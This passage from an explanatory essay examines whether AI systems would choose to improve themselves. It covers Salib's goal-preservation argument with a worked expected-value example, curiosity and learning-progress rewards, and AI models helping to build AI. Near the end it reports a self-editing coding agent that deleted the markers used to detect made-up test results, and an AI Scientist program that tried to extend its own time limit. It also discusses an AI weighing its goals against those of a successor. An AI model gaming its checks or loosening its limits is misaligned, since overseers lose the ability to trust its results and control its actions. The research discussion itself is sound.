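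Giving the successor the same reward wouldn't remove the danger, because a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward in training. In one experiment Salib cites, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, and during training there were always fewer keys than chests. When it later had twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might likewise come to value bending metal. A successor it trained with the same reward might discover that casting is quicker and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted.

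The first AI could copy its written reward into the successor, but it couldn't easily copy the goal it had actually learned. That goal is spread across billions of parameters, which an AI may find as hard to interpret as people do. Exact copies would share the goal, but if each valued only the metal it bent itself, they would compete for metal.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and passing its goals on to the improved version. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger would start, then stop once it understood. One that could already pass on its goals would have no reason to stop. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and passing on goals the hardest, because most people can follow the argument for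 AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody knows how to give a powerful AI the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs are about as capable as people, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

The practice example can be used to estimate how likely a harmful change of goals would have to be to outweigh the benefit of improvement. Suppose the robot has 100 requests ahead and improves by retraining, which has a probability q of changing its goals so much that it no longer does anything it now values. Retraining then yields 72 × (1 − q) successes on average, compared with 50 without it, so retraining is better by the robot's current goals if q is below about 31%. If the changed robot would work against its old goals, undoing one success at each of the 90 remaining requests, q would have to be below about 14%.

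The danger also depends on how the system improves itself. Writing down what "colander" means is very unlikely to give a robot a new goal, but a successor trained from scratch might well have one. So by Salib's argument, an AI has much less reason to avoid learning to talk than to avoid building its own replacement.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent must protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to, while Gallow finds a bias towards protecting goals even in agents with random desires. An AI without that bias might accept a successor with different goals.

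An AI could also understand the danger without acting on it. Salib notes that GPT-4 could readily explain the danger, including the one a successor poses to an AI. But a model can learn to explain a fear from text, just as Byrnes's imagined video-trained AI could learn to say "I'm hungry" without trying to get food.

### Rewards for learning

A system could keep learning without any such calculation if its designers rewarded learning itself. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent that tries to predict its observations and earns a reward when its predictions are poor. This reward draws the agent away from what it already knows, but also towards noise. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let a curious agent switch it to random channels. Because every switch surprised the agent, it learned much more slowly.

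Schmidhuber also proposed a remedy, rewarding improvement in the predictions instead of error. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later built robots on this principle, which they call learning progress. The errors in this table are invented.

| What the agent attends to | Error last week | Error this week | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticking clock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
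| Television static | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A parent talking to a child | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Rewarding an agent for learning progress, rather than for prediction error, would lead it to listen to the parent instead of watching the static. People's speech and writing suit such an agent well because they have patterns at every level, from which sounds go together to how one family makes jokes, so there is nearly always more to learn.

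In a 2006 experiment, Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan gave a robot a reward for learning progress and placed it among objects and a second robot that could respond to its sounds. The first robot initially explored the objects and later concentrated on vocal exchanges, although nobody had given it a drive to communicate. This is some evidence that a learner does not need a specific interest in people. But the exchanges were far simpler than language, so the experiment shows only how a learner might come to pay attention to a partner.

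Rewarding learning progress also has weaknesses. An agent new to language may find a fast conversation between adults as unpredictable as static, and it gets no reward for listening if its predictions don't improve. It would need simpler speech at first, like the speech parents use when they respond to babbling. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the knowledge is useful, so an agent might spend weeks learning the timing of traffic lights. Once it could read, it might make faster progress by reading alone than by talking with people.

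### Improvement as assigned work

AI companies already use their own models to help build new ones. Anthropic has reported that Claude writes much of the company's code. This is evidence that models can help improve AI systems, but only weak evidence that they want to. A model that speeds up a training run because an engineer asked it to may have no goal that a better successor would help achieve.

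Such work is some evidence against Salib's prediction, since models that can explain the danger of improved AI are helping to build it. He could answer that his prediction concerns systems that decide what to improve, which these models don't yet do.

A system can also rewrite its own code as an assigned task. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly edits its own program. Its success rate on a set of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. The agent didn't need to want to improve, because the researchers had built a loop that prompted it for each new version and tested the result. In one run, a version raised its score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up test results. Much like Salib's successor that casts paperclips, it scored better without doing what the score was meant to measure.

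Systems sometimes change their own code without being asked. The Tokyo company Sakana AI reported in 2024 that its AI Scientist, a program that runs machine-learning experiments, had tried to extend a time limit when its experiments ran too long, instead of making them run faster. A longer limit would have helped it finish those experiments but wouldn't have made it any better at later ones.

A system that improved itself as a means to its goal should take into account how much work it expects. With the figures in the practice example, it would practise without being told to if it expected a hundred requests, but not if it expected ten. A system that only followed instructions would practise whenever somebody asked, even with one request left.
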